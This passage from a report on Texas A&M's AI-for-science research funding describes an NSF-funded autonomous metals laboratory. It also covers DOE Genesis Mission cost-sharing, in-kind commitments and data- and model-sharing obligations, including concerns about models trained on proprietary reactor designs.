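Texas A&M's largest recent award for this kind of science came from outside the Genesis call. On 5 August, two weeks after DOE announced its selections, the university reported a six-year, $24.9 million grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a "self-driving" metals laboratory. The grant is roughly eight to twelve times the combined value of the four Phase I awards. The laboratory's full name is the Autonomous Robotic Metallurgist Materials Innovation Platform, or ARM-MIP (Texas A&M Stories, *Texas A&M to build self-driving laboratory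 for metals, open to researchers nationwide*, 2026). It will be at the System's RELLIS campus in Bryan, and Raymundo Arróyave, a materials scientist, directs it.

In a laboratory of this type, software suggests an alloy, robots make and test it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The choice matters because there are so many possible alloys. If a researcher mixes up to five metals in steps of 5 percent, there are

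24! / (20! × 4!) = 10,626

possible mixtures. ARM-MIP aims to make 50 alloys a month in its first year and more than 200 a month by its sixth. Going through all 10,626 would take almost 18 years at the first rate and over four at the second, and that is for one set of five metals and one way of processing them.

Researchers from universities, companies and national laboratories will be able to apply for time, and some will work remotely by sending in samples or a question. The plan is for more than 200 users a year. With 600 alloys in the first year, that is only about three per user, so the AI will have to choose well or many users will have to share results.

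The laboratory has much the same aim as the Genesis Mission, and Ji is in the photograph of its team. But it has a different funder and a different purpose, and it runs for six years instead of nine months. It is better evidence of Texas A&M's strength in AI for science than of the university's part in Genesis. A future Genesis team could apply to use the laboratory.

### What the university gives and what it gets

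Under the RFA, universities don't have to pay part of the cost of basic or applied research unless a topic or focus area requires it. Geological Finders/Keepers, where Chu and Perez won, doesn't require it.

The nuclear topic asks for a contribution from industry. Companies must cover at least the usual 20 percent of the cost of their work if it is research, and at least 50 percent if it is a demonstration. If Oklo did $50,000 worth of work on SHIELD, for example, it would pay at least $10,000 for research or $25,000 for a demonstration. Texas A&M says the team will "demonstrate" SHIELD on two reactor types, but trying new software on existing designs sounds more like research. The topic also requires a US-based member from the nuclear sector that can provide real operational data, which may well be worth more to SHIELD than the cash.

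The Department of Energy also "strongly encouraged" applicants to show that their institutions were committed to the work. A university could offer space or equipment cheaply, release staff from teaching, support students or give up some of its overheads. Applicants described these offers in an appendix and kept them out of the budget, so they didn't count as formal cost sharing.

Waiving overheads could noticeably increase the research money in a small award. Suppose TEES keeps $300,000 of an award and charges overheads at 50 percent of direct costs. Then $200,000 pays for research, and waiving the overheads would free up another $100,000. Time on VISION would be worth less. If the $45 million purchase price is spread over five years of constant use, a GPU costs about $1.35 an hour before electricity and staff, so two nodes for a month would cost around $16,000.

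Other federal awards can't count as a commitment. Texas A&M could therefore have offered time on VISION, which the System's regents paid for, but not the NSF grant for the metals laboratory. The university hasn't published what, if anything, it offered.

In return, the teams get access to DOE's AI models, data and computing, though they have to compete for time on the largest machines. Lux, the new computer at Oak Ridge, was running by November, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). Even a team that gets time on Lux therefore has little of Phase I left in which to use it.

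DOE also expects the teams to share. They should use the Genesis Mission Platform "when practical" and put their data and models on it, with descriptions that let other authorised users find and reuse them. They also have to take part in programme-wide coordination and tell DOE what their projects need. The RFA is inconsistent about what happens to the results. In one passage, DOE integrates "any resulting AI models, workflows, and data" into the mission, while in another it may integrate the successful ones.

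Sharing should be easy for Karthein, who already plans to release the core tools as open-source software. Perez and Chu could share most of their work too, although a landowner or mining company might object to the release of samples from a particular site. Sharing will be hardest for SHIELD because its most useful examples will contain Oklo's and Westinghouse's designs. Liu's team could probably share the agent's code, its instructions and test cases based on public reactors, without the companies' input files. But a model that Ji's team has trained on those files might reproduce parts of them, so the team will need to decide which documents to train on before it promises to share the model.
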